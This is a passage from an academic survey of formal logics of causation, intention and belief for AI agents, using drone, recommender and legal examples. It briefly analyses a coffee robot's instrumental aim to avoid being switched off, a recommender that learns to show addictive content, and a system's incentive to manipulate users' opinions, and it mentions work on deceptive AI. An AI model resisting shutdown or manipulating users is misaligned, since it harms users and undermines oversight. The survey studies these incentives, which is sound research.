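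Vitaliy Batusov and Mikhail Soutchanski proposed a definition of actual cause in this language in 2018, and Shakil Khan and Yves Lespérance reformulated it in 2021. The primary cause of $\varphi$ in a history $s$ is the action that made $\varphi$ true and that no later action undid. If $s_a$ is the situation in which action $a$ occurred, this means

$$\neg\varphi[s_a] \;\wedge\; \forall s'\,\big(do(a,s_a) \le s' \le s \;\rightarrow\; \varphi[s']\big).$$

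An earlier action is an indirect cause if it was a cause of the condition

$$\mathrm{Poss}(a) \wedge \mathrm{After}(a, \varphi),$$

which states that $a$ is possible and that $\varphi$ would hold after it. One then looks for the causes of that condition in the same way, back to the start of the history. Suzy and Billy are no longer a problem, because the bottle was whole before her rock hit it and broken from then on.

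Khan and Soutchanski give the example of a self-driving car that drives from one junction to a second and turns there. A hacker then corrupts its collision-avoidance system, and the car drives to a third junction and turns again. Turning with a corrupted system damages the car, so the second turn is the primary cause of the damage. The hack is an indirect cause because it made turning harmful, and the two drives are indirect causes because they brought the car to the third junction. The first turn, made before the hack, is not a cause.

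The framework represents knowledge the way the older logics represent belief, except that the situations an agent considers possible always include the actual one. Suppose the car does not know whether its system was already corrupted at the start. If it was, the first turn did the damage and the hack made no difference. The car is damaged either way, so it knows that it is damaged but not why.

In Khan and Lespérance's version, knowledge can also be the effect. For example, the controller's message causes the drone to know about the storm. This version does not cover beliefs that may be false. Khan and Soutchanski use knowledge rather than belief because belief revision would complicate the framework, and they assume that every agent observes every action, partly to avoid needing belief revision.

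### Goals in order of priority

To add intentions, Khan uses a theory of prioritised goals that he and Lespérance published in 2010. An agent's goals may conflict, but each has its own priority level, with 0 the highest. A path is an infinite continuation of the present in which every action is possible when it occurs. Let $P_{-1}$ be all the paths that start from situations the agent considers possible, and let $R_n$ be those among them that satisfy the goal at level $n$. The agent goes through its goals in order and keeps each one that it can combine with those it has already kept:

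$$P_n = \begin{cases} P_{n-1} \cap R_n & \text{if this set is not empty,} \\ P_{n-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The agent intends whatever is true on every path in $P_n$, for every $n$. At the start, the drone can reach the destination and visit the ridge on the way, so it intends both. Once it knows of the storm, no path goes through the ridge, so it skips that goal and still intends to reach the destination.

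Intentions in this theory lack the resistance to reconsideration that Bratman wanted them to have. The agent's list of goals is stable, but the agent recomputes its intentions after every action and drops one as soon as it can pursue a conflicting goal of higher priority.

The side-effect problem also recurs in full, because all the paths start from situations compatible with what the agent knows. A drone that intends to take the valley therefore also intends every consequence it knows this will have.

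### Why the drone took the valley

The full rescue scenario has a second drone and seven actions:

| Time | Action |
|---|---|
| 0 | The first drone takes off from the base |
| 1 | The controller tells it about the storm over the ridge |
| 2 | The controller asks it to visit the valley at some point |
| 3 | The controller tells the second drone about the storm |
| 4 | The controller sends the second drone the same request |
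| 5 | The first drone flies from the base to the valley |
| 6 | The first drone flies from the valley to the destination |

In this version, a request puts a new goal at level 0 of the receiver's list and pushes the other goals down one level. Rostamigiv and Khan report that the request at time 2 is the only cause of the first drone's intention to visit the valley. The request makes the visit the drone's top goal, so the drone intends it from then on, and the later request to the second drone does not affect that intention.

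However, their definitions seem to give a different answer on this map. After the warning at time 1, the drone can no longer fly to the ridge, so every path to the destination goes through the valley. The drone still intends to reach the destination, so by the definition of intention, it already intends to visit the valley one step before the request. This would make the warning the primary cause, which is plausible, since someone who is determined to arrive and learns that one of two roads is closed will normally intend to take the other.

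Rostamigiv and Khan's answer does follow if we add a safe third route to the map. Some paths to the destination then still avoid the valley after the warning, so the drone does not intend to visit the valley until the controller asks it to. The warning is not even an indirect cause of that intention, because the drone treats any request as its top goal and would have formed the same intention without hearing about the storm.

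On the original map, the two messages resemble the two rocks. Neither passes the but-for test, because each would have produced the intention without the other. In a structural model where either message is enough, both are causes under Halpern and Pearl's definition, but under the situation-calculus definition, only the earlier one is.

### From the action to the intention behind it

Rostamigiv and Khan define explanation recursively. An action explains an outcome if it is a cause of the outcome, or if it caused the intention behind another action that explains the outcome.

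The primary cause of the first drone's visit to the valley is the flight at time 5, so the flight is an explanation of the visit, though hardly an informative one. The take-off is also an explanation, because the drone had to be in the air. If the drone flew there intending to visit the valley, then whatever caused this intention explains the visit too. On Rostamigiv and Khan's account, the controller's request caused it. One could then ask what intention lay behind the request. Khan suggests a prior commitment to safety as a possible answer in another scenario, but in this one the controller starts without any goals.

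The storm is not in this chain because in the situation calculus only actions can be causes, and the storm is a standing condition that no action in the history produced. People who ask why the drone avoided the ridge will probably want to hear about the storm, which a structural model can count as a cause.

Khan adds the step from the flight to the intention behind it as a premise, which the black-box module is supposed to supply. The step does not follow from the theory. The module's choice of intention matters because at time 5 the drone intends both to visit the valley and to reach the destination. If the module selects the destination, the explanation stops at the flight, since the drone had that intention from the start and no action caused it. The definition rules out intentions that the drone lacks according to the theory, but it provides no way to choose among those the drone has.

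A learned component could fill this gap, for instance a classifier trained on flights whose purposes people have labelled. The rest of the explanation would still be a logical deduction, but it would depend on a statistical guess about which intention produced the flight.

### Uncertain outcomes, simultaneous moves and continuous change

Rostamigiv and Khan acknowledged in 2023 that their work was limited to actions that are fully observable, have fixed outcomes, and occur one at a time in a known order. They also acknowledged that it covered only causes that achieve an effect, not those that maintain it against threats.

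In 2024, Rostamigiv and others began to relax the requirement of fixed outcomes. *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv, 2025) develops this work and gives the example of a robot that passes through two risky locations, either of which may leave it vulnerable. Someone later finds that the robot is vulnerable but does not know where it became so. Three of the four ways the journey could have gone fit this finding. The move into the first location *certainly causes* the vulnerability because it is a cause in all three: either the robot became vulnerable there, or it had to pass through there to reach the second location. The move into the second location only *possibly causes* the vulnerability.

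The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of uncertain actions, so Khan and colleagues prove that one can reduce a question about causes, step by step, to a question about the initial situation, without first listing every history. But their definitions ignore how likely each outcome was, and this version covers only the causes of facts about the world, not of knowledge or intentions.

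Other work lets agents choose their moves at the same time. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (2025) connects structural causal models to concurrent game structures. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, use games with probabilistic outcomes. They consider what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, and aim to give each agent a fair numerical share of the responsibility.

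Continuous change creates a separate difficulty, because an effect may come long after its cause. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (Khan, Mehmood and Zilles, 2026) gives the example of a nuclear plant whose core starts at −50 degrees. A pipe ruptures after 5 seconds, and the temperature rises by 35 degrees a second. At 15 seconds the cooling system also fails, and the rate increases to 100 degrees a second. Someone measures the radiation at 20 seconds, and the core passes 1,000 degrees at 22 seconds. The paper's definition of primary cause correctly selects the cooling failure, which began the phase in which the core crossed this threshold, even though the measurement was the last action before the crossing.

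Khan and colleagues check their definition with a modified but-for test. They replace the cause with an action that does nothing. If another action then becomes the primary cause, they replace that too, and so on until none is left. They prove that the effect then disappears or the remaining history becomes impossible, unless a relevant process was already under way at the start. In the example, one replacement is enough, because with the ruptured pipe alone the core reaches only 685 degrees before someone fixes the pipe at 26 seconds. They admit that the theorem does not show that the definition is correct, because a definition under which the last real action is always the cause would also pass. The definition also leaves out indirect causes and compound effects.

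Liu and Belle prefer a simpler counterfactual definition. They define the cause as the shortest opening part of a history after which the effect holds until the end, and without which it would not have come about. When they remove that part, they also drop any later actions that the removal makes impossible. Because of its simplicity, the definition handles backup causes poorly. If Suzy throws first and Billy second, the bottle still breaks when only Suzy's throw is removed, so the definition counts both throws together as the cause. Liu and Belle don't claim that their account is strictly better than the others.

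### Knowing what would have happened

Explaining a choice may also require stating what an agent knew about the alternatives. *Thinking About Causation* (Barbero, Schulz and colleagues, 2020) adds knowledge to structural models for this purpose. Each model has one set of equations and a set of value assignments that the agent considers possible, all of which satisfy the equations.

In their example, a sprinkler works ($S = 1$) exactly if someone pushes a button ($B = 1$) and a circuit is closed ($C = 1$). An agent sees that nobody has pushed the button and that the sprinkler is off. The circuit is in fact closed, but the agent doesn't know this. Writing $[B{=}1]$ for "if one set $B$ to 1" and $K$ for "the agent knows that", we get:

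- $[B{=}1]\,S{=}1$ is true, because pushing the button would start the sprinkler.
- $K[B{=}1]\,S{=}1$ is false, because in one of the two assignments the agent considers possible, the circuit is open and pushing the button would do nothing.

The language also has an operator for observing something new. With it, one can derive that if the agent had pushed the button and seen the sprinkler start, it would have known that the circuit was closed. The axiom that connects knowledge with intervention is

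$$[X{=}x]\,K\gamma \;\leftrightarrow\; K[X{=}x]\,\gamma.$$

The agent therefore learns nothing from an intervention alone that it could not already have predicted, and it needs an observation to learn more. The axiom assumes that the agent knows about the intervention, which is reasonable when the agent is imagining its own actions but less so when someone else intervenes. Barbero and colleagues prove that their axioms are sound and complete.

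These logics cover only one agent, and that agent cannot be uncertain about the equations of its causal model. The second restriction is serious for a drone that learns its causal model from data, because it would be least sure of the equations.

Emiliano Lorini's *A Rule-based Modal View of Causal Reasoning* (2023) represents causal information with rules instead of equations. Its languages can express causal necessity, causal possibility and counterfactual conditionals. Lorini relates the rules to structural equations and the conditionals to the revision of belief bases. The link to belief bases is relevant to BDI agents, which store their beliefs in them. But the operators describe only what the causal rules imply, and not, as Barbero and colleagues' language does, what an agent knows about those rules.

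### Belief, intention, cause and probability

| Formalism | Belief | Intention | Cause | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halpern and Pearl's structural models | Only as probabilities, used to assign blame | No | Actual causes | Yes |
| Situation calculus with knowledge and prioritised goals | Knowledge only | Yes | Actual causes, including causes of knowledge and intentions | No |
| Nondeterministic situation calculus (2025 version) | No | No | Possible and certain causes | No |
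| Situation calculus with continuous change (2026 version) | No | No | Primary causes of simple effects | No |
| Epistemic causal models | Knowledge only | No | Counterfactuals and direct effects | No |
| Lorini's causal rules | No | No | Causal necessity and counterfactuals | No |

Only the situation calculus with prioritised goals can treat an intention as something to explain, but it cannot represent a fallible detector. When the drone senses whether there is a storm, it discards every possibility that disagrees with the actual weather, so it cannot sense a storm that isn't there. A modeller could have the drone sense the alarm instead, but then it would know only that the alarm had gone off, not that there was a storm, and the axiom for flying would let it head for the ridge. Khan mentions a 1999 treatment of noisy sensors by Fahiem Bacchus, Joseph Halpern and Hector Levesque as a way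 to relax the assumption that agents observe every action, but does not build it into the theory.

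## Defining intention from a causal model and the agent's preferences

A modeller gives the drone a ranked list of goals in the situation calculus, and a set of intention-accessible worlds in Rao and Georgeff's logic. The modeller can instead derive an agent's intentions from what it expects its options to cause and how much it values the results. To test whether the agent intended an outcome, the modeller supposes that the outcome would have happened anyway and checks whether the agent would still have had a reason to act as it did. Ward and colleagues give the example of Alice, who waters her plants. If the plants were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she waters them to make them grow.

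An intention in this sense is an outcome for whose sake an agent acts, not a commitment of the kind Bratman described.

### Adding decisions and utilities to a causal model

Definitions of this kind need a model in which an agent makes a choice. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses the structural causal influence model, which adds utility variables and decision variables to a structural causal model. *Utility variables* are numerical, and no other variable depends on them. *Decision variables* have no equation until the agent selects a policy, which then serves as the equation. The inputs to that equation are the variables the agent can observe when it decides. Once the policy is in place, the model is an ordinary structural causal model, so one can intervene on it in the usual way.

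Ward and colleagues' main example is a system that recommends videos. A user prefers comedy or drama, each with probability 0.5, and the system knows which. It can show a comedy, a drama or something addictive. The user watches if the content matches the preference or is addictive. The system's utility is 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise. Always showing addictive content has an expected utility of 1, and so does always showing what the user prefers. Always showing comedy has an expected utility of 0.5.

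### Affecting a variable and bringing about an outcome

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, give an agent a probability distribution over causal models and background conditions, and a utility for every complete way things could turn out. They then define three notions:

1. The agent *intended the action* $a$ if it performed $a$, had at least one other option, and expected no other option to have a higher utility.
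2. It *intends to affect* the variables $O$ by doing $a$ if some set $O'$ that includes $O$ meets two conditions. If $O'$ were certain to take the values that $a$ gives it, some alternative to $a$ would have at least as high an expected utility. And no smaller part of $O'$ has this property.
3. It *intends to bring about* the outcome $O = o$ if it intends to affect $O$, considers $o$ a possible result of $a$, and expects no other possible value of $O$ to be better.

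The larger set $O'$ is needed for agents with several motives. Suppose Louis plants a bomb to kill two people. Each death is worth 50 to him, and planting the bomb costs him 1, so he expects a utility of 99. If one victim were going to die anyway, doing nothing would give him only 50, and he would still plant the bomb. Doing nothing is better only if both deaths would happen anyway, which gives him 100. The smallest set that removes his motive therefore contains both deaths, and he intends to affect both. If he cared about only one of the victims, the set would need only that death, and the other would be an unintended by-product.

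The second definition compares $a$ only with alternatives in a *reference set*, which the modeller chooses. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show why with a philanthropist, Daniel, who can fund one of two programmes. The first would support five schools and four clinics, and the second two schools and five clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him, and either programme has an overhead of 1. He picks the first, which gives 8, and most people would say that he intends to support both the schools and the clinics. But if the five schools were certain to be supported anyway, the second programme would give 9, so the schools alone would remove his reason for choosing the first. The clinics then belong to no smallest set of outcomes that would remove that reason, so he does not count as intending to support them. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, that alternative gives 5 when the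 schools are certain, 4 when the clinics are, and 9 when both are. Only both together reach the original 8, so he counts as intending both.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest comparing the agent's action with a default such as doing nothing, and sometimes also with whatever society regards as the moral choice. They accept that people may disagree about which alternatives to include, as they may about the right causal model.

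### Two faults in the third definition

Ward and colleagues build on the second definition but find two faults in the third. Under that definition, an agent can intend an outcome that it cannot influence, and it can fail to intend the outcome that was its reason for acting.

A variant of the recommender, with invented numbers, shows both. Suppose 40 per cent of users prefer comedy, 40 per cent prefer drama, and 20 per cent fall asleep with the app running, which counts as five times as much viewing. The system cannot make anyone fall asleep. Always showing addictive content gives $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 5 = 1.8$, and always showing comedy gives 1.4. If viewing were certain to be the same either way, comedy would do just as well, so the system intends to affect viewing. But the best possible value of viewing is the amount recorded for a sleeper. By the third definition, the system therefore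 intends to bring about sleepers' viewing, which it cannot influence, and does not intend to bring about ordinary viewing, even though it chose addictive content to increase it.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner partly foresaw this. They note that it sounds odd to say someone who buys a lottery ticket "intends" to win five million dollars, and that "hopes" would be a better word. They also suggest that hopes might include all reasonably good outcomes, not just the best. That would include ordinary viewing again, but it would not exclude the sleepers.

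### Guaranteeing an outcome only in some settings

The remedy of Ward and colleagues is to guarantee outcomes only under some background conditions. They call a full assignment of values to the background conditions a *setting*. An agent that follows policy $\pi$ *intentionally causes* the outcomes of the variables $O$ in setting $e$ if:

1. There is a set of variables $Y$ that includes $O$, and a set of settings for each variable in $Y$, such that $e$ is among the settings for every variable in $O$.
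2. For some alternative policy $\hat\pi$ in the reference set,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{U} U\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum_{U} U_{Y_{\pi|W}}\Big].$$

3. No smaller choice of variables or settings satisfies this inequality.

The left side is the expected total utility of $\pi$, the policy the agent follows. The right side is the expected total utility of the alternative, $\hat\pi$, except that in the chosen settings $W$, each variable in $Y$ takes the value it would have had under $\pi$. If the right side is at least as large, the agent would lose no expected utility by switching to $\hat\pi$, provided it kept those outcomes. Those outcomes are therefore its reason for choosing $\pi$ over $\hat\pi$.

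The outcome an agent intends can differ between settings. A spy who sends signals to lure submarines into minefields intends them to go east or west, depending on where the mines are. If a signal fails to arrive and a submarine enters the minefield by chance, the spy did not intentionally cause this, since it would have happened anyway.

### What the recommender intends

In the original recommender example, suppose the system always shows addictive content, and compare this with always showing comedy. The left side of the inequality is 1. With nothing guaranteed, the right side is 0.5, because only comedy fans watch. If drama fans are certain to watch, the right side rises to $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 1 = 1$, and the inequality holds. Guaranteeing that comedy fans watch leaves the right side at 0.5, because they already watch. So compared with always showing comedy, the system intentionally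 causes drama fans to watch, but not comedy fans.

| Alternative policy | Expected utility | Who must be certain to watch | Utility then | What the system intends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always comedy | 0.5 | Drama fans | 1 | That drama fans watch |
| Always drama | 0.5 | Comedy fans | 1 | That comedy fans watch |
| What the user prefers | 1 | Nobody | 1 | Nothing |

In the last row, the alternative policy is as good as the system's own even when no outcome is guaranteed. The smallest set of outcomes that must be guaranteed is empty, so the system intends nothing.

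These verdicts are compatible if they concern different comparisons. The system's interest in viewing explains why it shows addictive content rather than showing everyone comedies, but nothing in the model explains why it shows addictive content rather than what people like. Someone who worries about manipulation will mostly care about the second comparison, for which the definition yields no intention.

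The definition is also unclear about reference sets with several policies. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner look for the smallest set of outcomes that makes the best alternative as good as the chosen action. If we apply that rule here, adding "what the user prefers" to the reference set removes every intention, even if the reference set also contains "always comedy". If we instead consider one alternative at a time, the system still intends both kinds of fan to watch.

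### Side effects and means

Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If the payout is worth 10 to him and the garage 4, burning the garage gains him 6 and leaving it alone gains him 0. He intends to collect the insurance because, if the payout were certain either way, leaving the garage alone would gain him 10 and he would not burn it. He does not intend to destroy the car because, if its destruction were certain either way, leaving the garage alone would still gain him 0 and he would still burn it.

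Bob's certainty about the car doesn't affect this result, so the definition also handles the dental patient who is sure that a filling will hurt. She would have a reason to stay at home if the filling were guaranteed whether or not she went, but not if the pain were, so she intends the filling and not the pain. Unlike Rao and Georgeff's logic, this definition doesn't require adding a world without pain to her intentions.

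The result depends on how finely the model divides up events. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop, where it will hit one man and stop. If the model has separate variables for the man being hit and for his death, whoever pulls the lever intends to hit him but not to kill him. If the model has a variable only for his death, and the death stops the trolley, they intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the second model is right for someone who cannot even imagine hitting the man without killing him.

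Means to an end count as intended. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that fetches coffee. It has to get beans, operate the espresso machine and resist any attempt to switch it off before the coffee is ready. If any of these steps were certain to happen anyway, the robot could skip that step and do just as well, so it intends all of them. A robot that wants only coffee therefore also intends to avoid being shut down. Writers on AI safety call such aims *instrumental goals*.

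The minimality condition that keeps side effects out can also exclude one of the agent's goals. In an example that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner credit to Sander Beckers, a student values good grades at 10 and the job they lead to at 10, and studying costs 1, so studying gives 19. If good grades were certain, the job would follow, and not studying would give 20. If only the job were certain, not studying would give 10. The smallest set of outcomes whose certainty would remove the reason to study therefore contains only the grades, so under the definition the student does not intend to get the job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner fix this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades bring, which separates the grades as a means from the grades as something enjoyable. Ward and colleagues keep the minimality condition, so the example affects their definition too.

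### Intended outcomes and actual causes

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own causal model. Suppose the alternative policy would have led to the same outcome in setting $e$. Guaranteeing the outcome in $e$ would then change nothing, so one could leave $e$ out, and the set of settings would not have been the smallest. So the alternative must lead to a different outcome in $e$. It follows that an agent never intentionally causes something that would happen whatever it did, which resolves the example of the sleeping users.

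Under this definition, whether an agent intended an outcome depends on the agent's own causal model. In an old philosophical example, a man driving to his uncle's house to kill him becomes so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. In the man's model, the pedestrian and the uncle are different people, so although he wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, he did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian.

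The proof shows that the outcome passes the simple but-for test, which is stricter than actual causation because it fails when there is a backup cause. Suppose Suzy wants a bottle broken, which is worth 1 to her, and throwing a rock lowers her utility by 0.1. She thinks there is an even chance that Billy is ready to throw if she doesn't, so her expected utility is 0.9 if she throws and 0.5 if she doesn't. If the bottle were certain to break when Billy isn't ready, not throwing would give 1, so those settings are enough to make not throwing better. When Billy is ready, the definition implies that Suzy does not intentionally cause the bottle to break, although her rock breaks it as she wanted. Halpern and Pearl's definition of actual causation counts her throw as the cause whether or not Billy is ready, and most people would probably say that she broke the bottle intentionally in both cases.

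### Reading possible intentions off the graph

One can draw a causal model as a graph with an arrow from each variable to those that depend on it directly. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome of $O$ only if a path of arrows leads from its decision through $O$ to a utility. In the garage example, an arrow leads from Bob's decision to the car, but none leads from the car to anything he values. Ward and colleagues also prove that, conversely, for any graph with such a path, one can choose equations and probabilities under which the agent intends an outcome of $O$. The path shows only that an intention is possible. For example, the student's graph has such a path through the job, but she does not intend to get the job.

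Everitt and colleagues had found the same criterion for a related concept, the *instrumental control incentive*. An agent has such an incentive on $X$, given what it observes, if for every optimal policy there is some decision $d$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}\big[U_{X_d}\big] \neq \mathbb{E}\big[U\big].$$

Here $U_{X_d}$ is the total utility if $X$ took the value it would have under $d$ while everything else followed the decision actually made. The inequality means that the decision's influence on $X$ matters to the agent.

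An incentive of this kind depends on the situation and on all optimal policies, while an intention concerns the reasons for one policy. The recommender has an incentive to control whether people watch, because a drama fan would not watch if its choice affected them as a comedy does. It has this incentive whatever the reference set contains, but it does not intend that people watch when its policy is compared with showing users what they prefer.

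Designers can apply the path criterion before they know any of the numbers. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a system earns utility from clicks, and the posts it shows can change users' opinions and therefore what they click on. A path leads from the posts through users' opinions to the utility, so the system may have an incentive to manipulate those opinions. The designers could instead reward the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the users' original preferences. The system would then gain nothing by changing users' opinions, as long as the predictions exclude the effects of earlier posts. Designers need to know the causal graph to apply the criterion, and they cannot use it to measure how strong an incentive is.

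### Ashton's seven requirements

In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, Ashton (2021) derives requirements for such definitions mainly from English and American criminal law. The first version lists twelve requirements, and the 2022 version lists seven. Ward and colleagues check their definition against these seven and believe it meets all but the one about side effects, which they leave out on purpose. It seems more doubtful that the definition meets two of the others.

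| Requirement | Does the definition meet it? |
|---|---|
| The agent foresees that its action can cause the result | Yes, by the theorem about actual causes |
| The result need not be likely | Yes, any possible setting can count |
| What matters is the agent's own view of causes and risks | Yes |
| Intent does not depend on success | Only with a small change |
| Necessary means to an intended end are intended | Yes |
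| Almost certain side effects are indirectly intended | No |
| Intending a future result requires a commitment to act | Only in a weak sense |

The requirement about success comes from the law of attempted crimes. An assassin who shoots from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill. But Ward and colleagues define what an agent intentionally causes in a particular setting, and in settings where the bullet misses, the victim survives whatever the assassin does, so he intentionally causes nothing. Their answer is that intent depends on the agent's model and not on reality. This works for a bomber who has unknowingly bought a fake bomb, since the bomb may explode in his model, but not for a miss that the assassin himself thought possible. One could repair the definition by adding that an agent *intends* an outcome if it intentionally causes that outcome in at least one setting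 it considers possible. The assassin then intends the death when he fires, even if he misses.

The law is stricter about side effects than the definition is. Someone who bombs a plane for the insurance money, knowing that the passengers will almost certainly die, can be guilty of murder without wanting anyone dead. Lawyers call this *oblique* intent. Ashton proposes that an agent obliquely intends a result if it intends some other result by the same action and is almost certain that the first will follow, either from the action or from the action together with the intended result. The second possibility covers an unreliable bomb, where the deaths may be unlikely overall but are nearly certain if the bomb goes off. A companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021), adds this notion to the counterfactual approach.

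Distinguishing direct from oblique intent helps with a case that Khaitovich and Özgün's logic handled poorly, in which a drone weighs the noise over a village and takes the valley route anyway. The drone does not directly intend the disturbance, because it would have no reason to choose another route if the disturbance were guaranteed. It does intend the disturbance obliquely, as does a drone that foresees the noise without weighing it.

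### Is a policy a commitment?

Ward and colleagues argue that their definition captures commitment because it concerns the choice of a whole policy, so the agent has already committed its future decisions. Ashton lends this some support. An algorithm that runs a fixed policy is arguably committed to acting in certain ways later, and this might be easier to prove than with a human, because one can examine the algorithm.

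This is commitment only in the sense that the policy specifies what the agent will do in every situation. Suppose a drone's policy is to head for whichever route its detector currently rates as safer. As passing clouds change the ratings, it turns towards the ridge, then the valley, then the ridge again. It always follows its policy, but a ground crew in the valley could not count on its arrival, as they could if it had formed an intention, in Bratman's sense, to take the valley route.

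If turning back drains the battery and a wasted wait for the crew lowers the drone's utility, the best policy will usually keep to one route. But the drone then stays on course because of its utilities, and its intention contributes nothing. The definitions based on utility also assume that the agent has already worked out its best course of action, whereas on Bratman's account commitment spares the agent that work. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that agents do not have complete probabilities and utilities, and that constructing them takes real computational effort. They also remark that Cohen and Levesque's definition took so much work partly because it had to keep an agent committed to a plan over time. A definition that does not attempt this can be simpler, but it loses most of what Bratman meant by commitment.

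*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) builds more directly on *Intention is choice with commitment*. It is a thesis on Markov decision processes, in which an agent acts repeatedly and each action changes the state of the world with given probabilities. The thesis defines intention through persistent goals, and uses maximum and minimum probabilities to express the agent's beliefs about whether it has achieved a goal or still can. It therefore combines persistence with numerical uncertainty, which the older logics kept apart. The thesis also notes that no formal definition of intention is generally accepted, and that a well-known textbook by Shoham and Leyton-Brown calls the attempt to find one "the road to hell".

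### One decision, and a model to base it on

Ward and colleagues limit their results to models with a single decision. They consider this sufficient for many systems, because the choice of a policy can be treated as the decision, and they leave models with several decisions to future work. Everitt and colleagues mention that one can instead assign policies to the later decisions in advance, so that those decisions behave like ordinary variables. With either method, it is hard to say what the drone intended by its third turn, because someone would first have to decide which of its other turns to hold fixed. Ashton's longer list includes the requirement that the agent intended the result at the moment it acted, and a court would normally ask about one act, not a whole policy.

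The subjective definition also presupposes that the agent has a causal model and a utility function. Many trained agents are *model-free*, meaning they learn which actions tend to earn reward without learning to predict what those actions will cause. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) discusses whether such agents can have intentions. It uses the legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition, under which an agent intends a result if it wants the result, believes that its action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. This definition does not explicitly require planning. A reward for the result could count as wanting it, and training makes actions that bring it about more probable. The paper acknowledges, however, that this may stretch the word "belief" too far, since a model-free agent does not know whether the result is possible from its current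 state.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts a definition of this kind from Ward and others for an account of deception, but assesses intent at the level of design. It counts an outcome as intentional if the algorithm has its structure because that structure causes the outcome. This makes intent easier to assess, because designers can explain their choices, but the intent being assessed is the designers'. The recommender's designers may have wanted only to please its users, yet it may have learned a policy of showing them addictive content.

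Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural definition, under which an agent intends an outcome if it changes its policy when someone guarantees that outcome. One can apply this definition without knowing the agent's model or utilities.

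## Turning learned predictions into beliefs and revising intentions

The logics and definitions above start from beliefs or probabilities that an agent already has. A drone with a trained detector has to derive them from the detector's scores.

### Three clear legs and a storm

Suppose the drone's route has three legs. The detector takes a picture of the sky over the first leg and outputs a storm probability of 0.1, so its confidence that the leg is clear is 0.9. Because this is above the programmer's threshold of 0.85, the drone adds *clear(leg1)* to its belief base. The other two legs get the same score, so the drone adds a similar entry for each. The belief base now lists all three legs as clear but doesn't store the probabilities.

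The plan for this route has the context condition that all three legs are clear. A BDI program normally looks up each part of such a condition separately, so it finds all three and the drone takes off. But if each leg has a 0.9 probability of being clear, independently of the others, the probability that all three are clear is only $0.9^3 = 0.729$. If arriving is worth 10, a crash is worth −100 and every storm causes a crash, the flight is worth about −20 on average, so the drone should have stayed on the ground.

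Without independence, the same three entries are consistent with a probability as high as 0.9, if storms always cover all three legs at once, or as low as 0.7, if no two legs ever have storms together.

A more careful programmer could apply the threshold to the whole condition too. The drone would then believe of each leg that it is clear, without believing that all three are. In the belief logics, no set of accessible worlds can represent these beliefs, because if each leg is clear in every accessible world, then all three are.

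A higher threshold does not help in general, as Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox of 1961 shows. *Probabilistic Acceptance* (2013) constructs the paradox for a threshold of $1 - \varepsilon$ using a lottery with $1/\varepsilon$ tickets, rounded up. A threshold of 0.85 therefore needs seven tickets. If the drone knows that exactly one of seven legs has a storm, and each is equally likely to have it, then each leg is clear with probability 6/7, or about 0.857. The drone believes that each leg is clear, and if it combines these beliefs, it contradicts its knowledge that one leg has a storm. With a threshold of 0.99, a hundred legs produce the same contradiction.

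### Thresholds that happen to work

For a given set of probabilities, some thresholds do keep beliefs closed under deduction. Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025), in *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change*, prove exactly which ones, assuming that every possible world has a positive probability. For a threshold $\lambda$ above one half, let $\lambda_M$ be the lowest probability of any statement that reaches it. The beliefs are closed if and only if there is a statement $\psi$ with

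$$P(\psi) = \lambda_M \quad\text{and}\quad 1 - \lambda_M < \min_{\omega \in \psi} P(\omega).$$

Here $\omega$ ranges over the worlds in which $\psi$ is true. Each of these worlds must be more probable than all the worlds in which $\psi$ is false combined. If so, the agent believes $\psi$ and whatever follows from it.

In the example of three independent legs, there are eight worlds. All legs are clear in one, with probability 0.729. Three worlds have one storm (0.081 each), three have two storms (0.009 each), and one has three storms (0.001). At a threshold of 0.85, $\lambda_M$ is 0.891, the probability of the all-clear world plus two of the one-storm worlds. The excluded worlds have a total probability of 0.109, which is more than 0.081, so the condition fails. It holds only in these ranges:

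| Threshold | Strongest belief |
|---|---|
| Above 0.5, up to 0.729 | All three legs are clear |
| Above 0.919, up to 0.972 | At most one leg has a storm |
| Above 0.991, up to 0.999 | At least one leg is clear |
| Above 0.999 | Only logical truths |

None of these helps the drone much. At 0.7 its beliefs are consistent, but it flies a route that has a storm 27 per cent of the time. At 0.95 it no longer believes that any particular leg is clear, so it never meets the context condition. The ranges also change with every new picture, so a programmer cannot choose a safe threshold in advance.

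Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory of belief removes the need to search for a threshold that happens to work. It calls a statement stable if its probability would stay at or above a chosen level whatever evidence compatible with the statement the agent learned. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) explains that, with finitely many worlds, there is always a strongest stable statement, and that an agent that accepts exactly its consequences has logically closed beliefs. For the three legs and a level of 0.85, however, the strongest stable statement is that at least one leg is clear, so the drone's beliefs are logically closed but too weak for it to take off.

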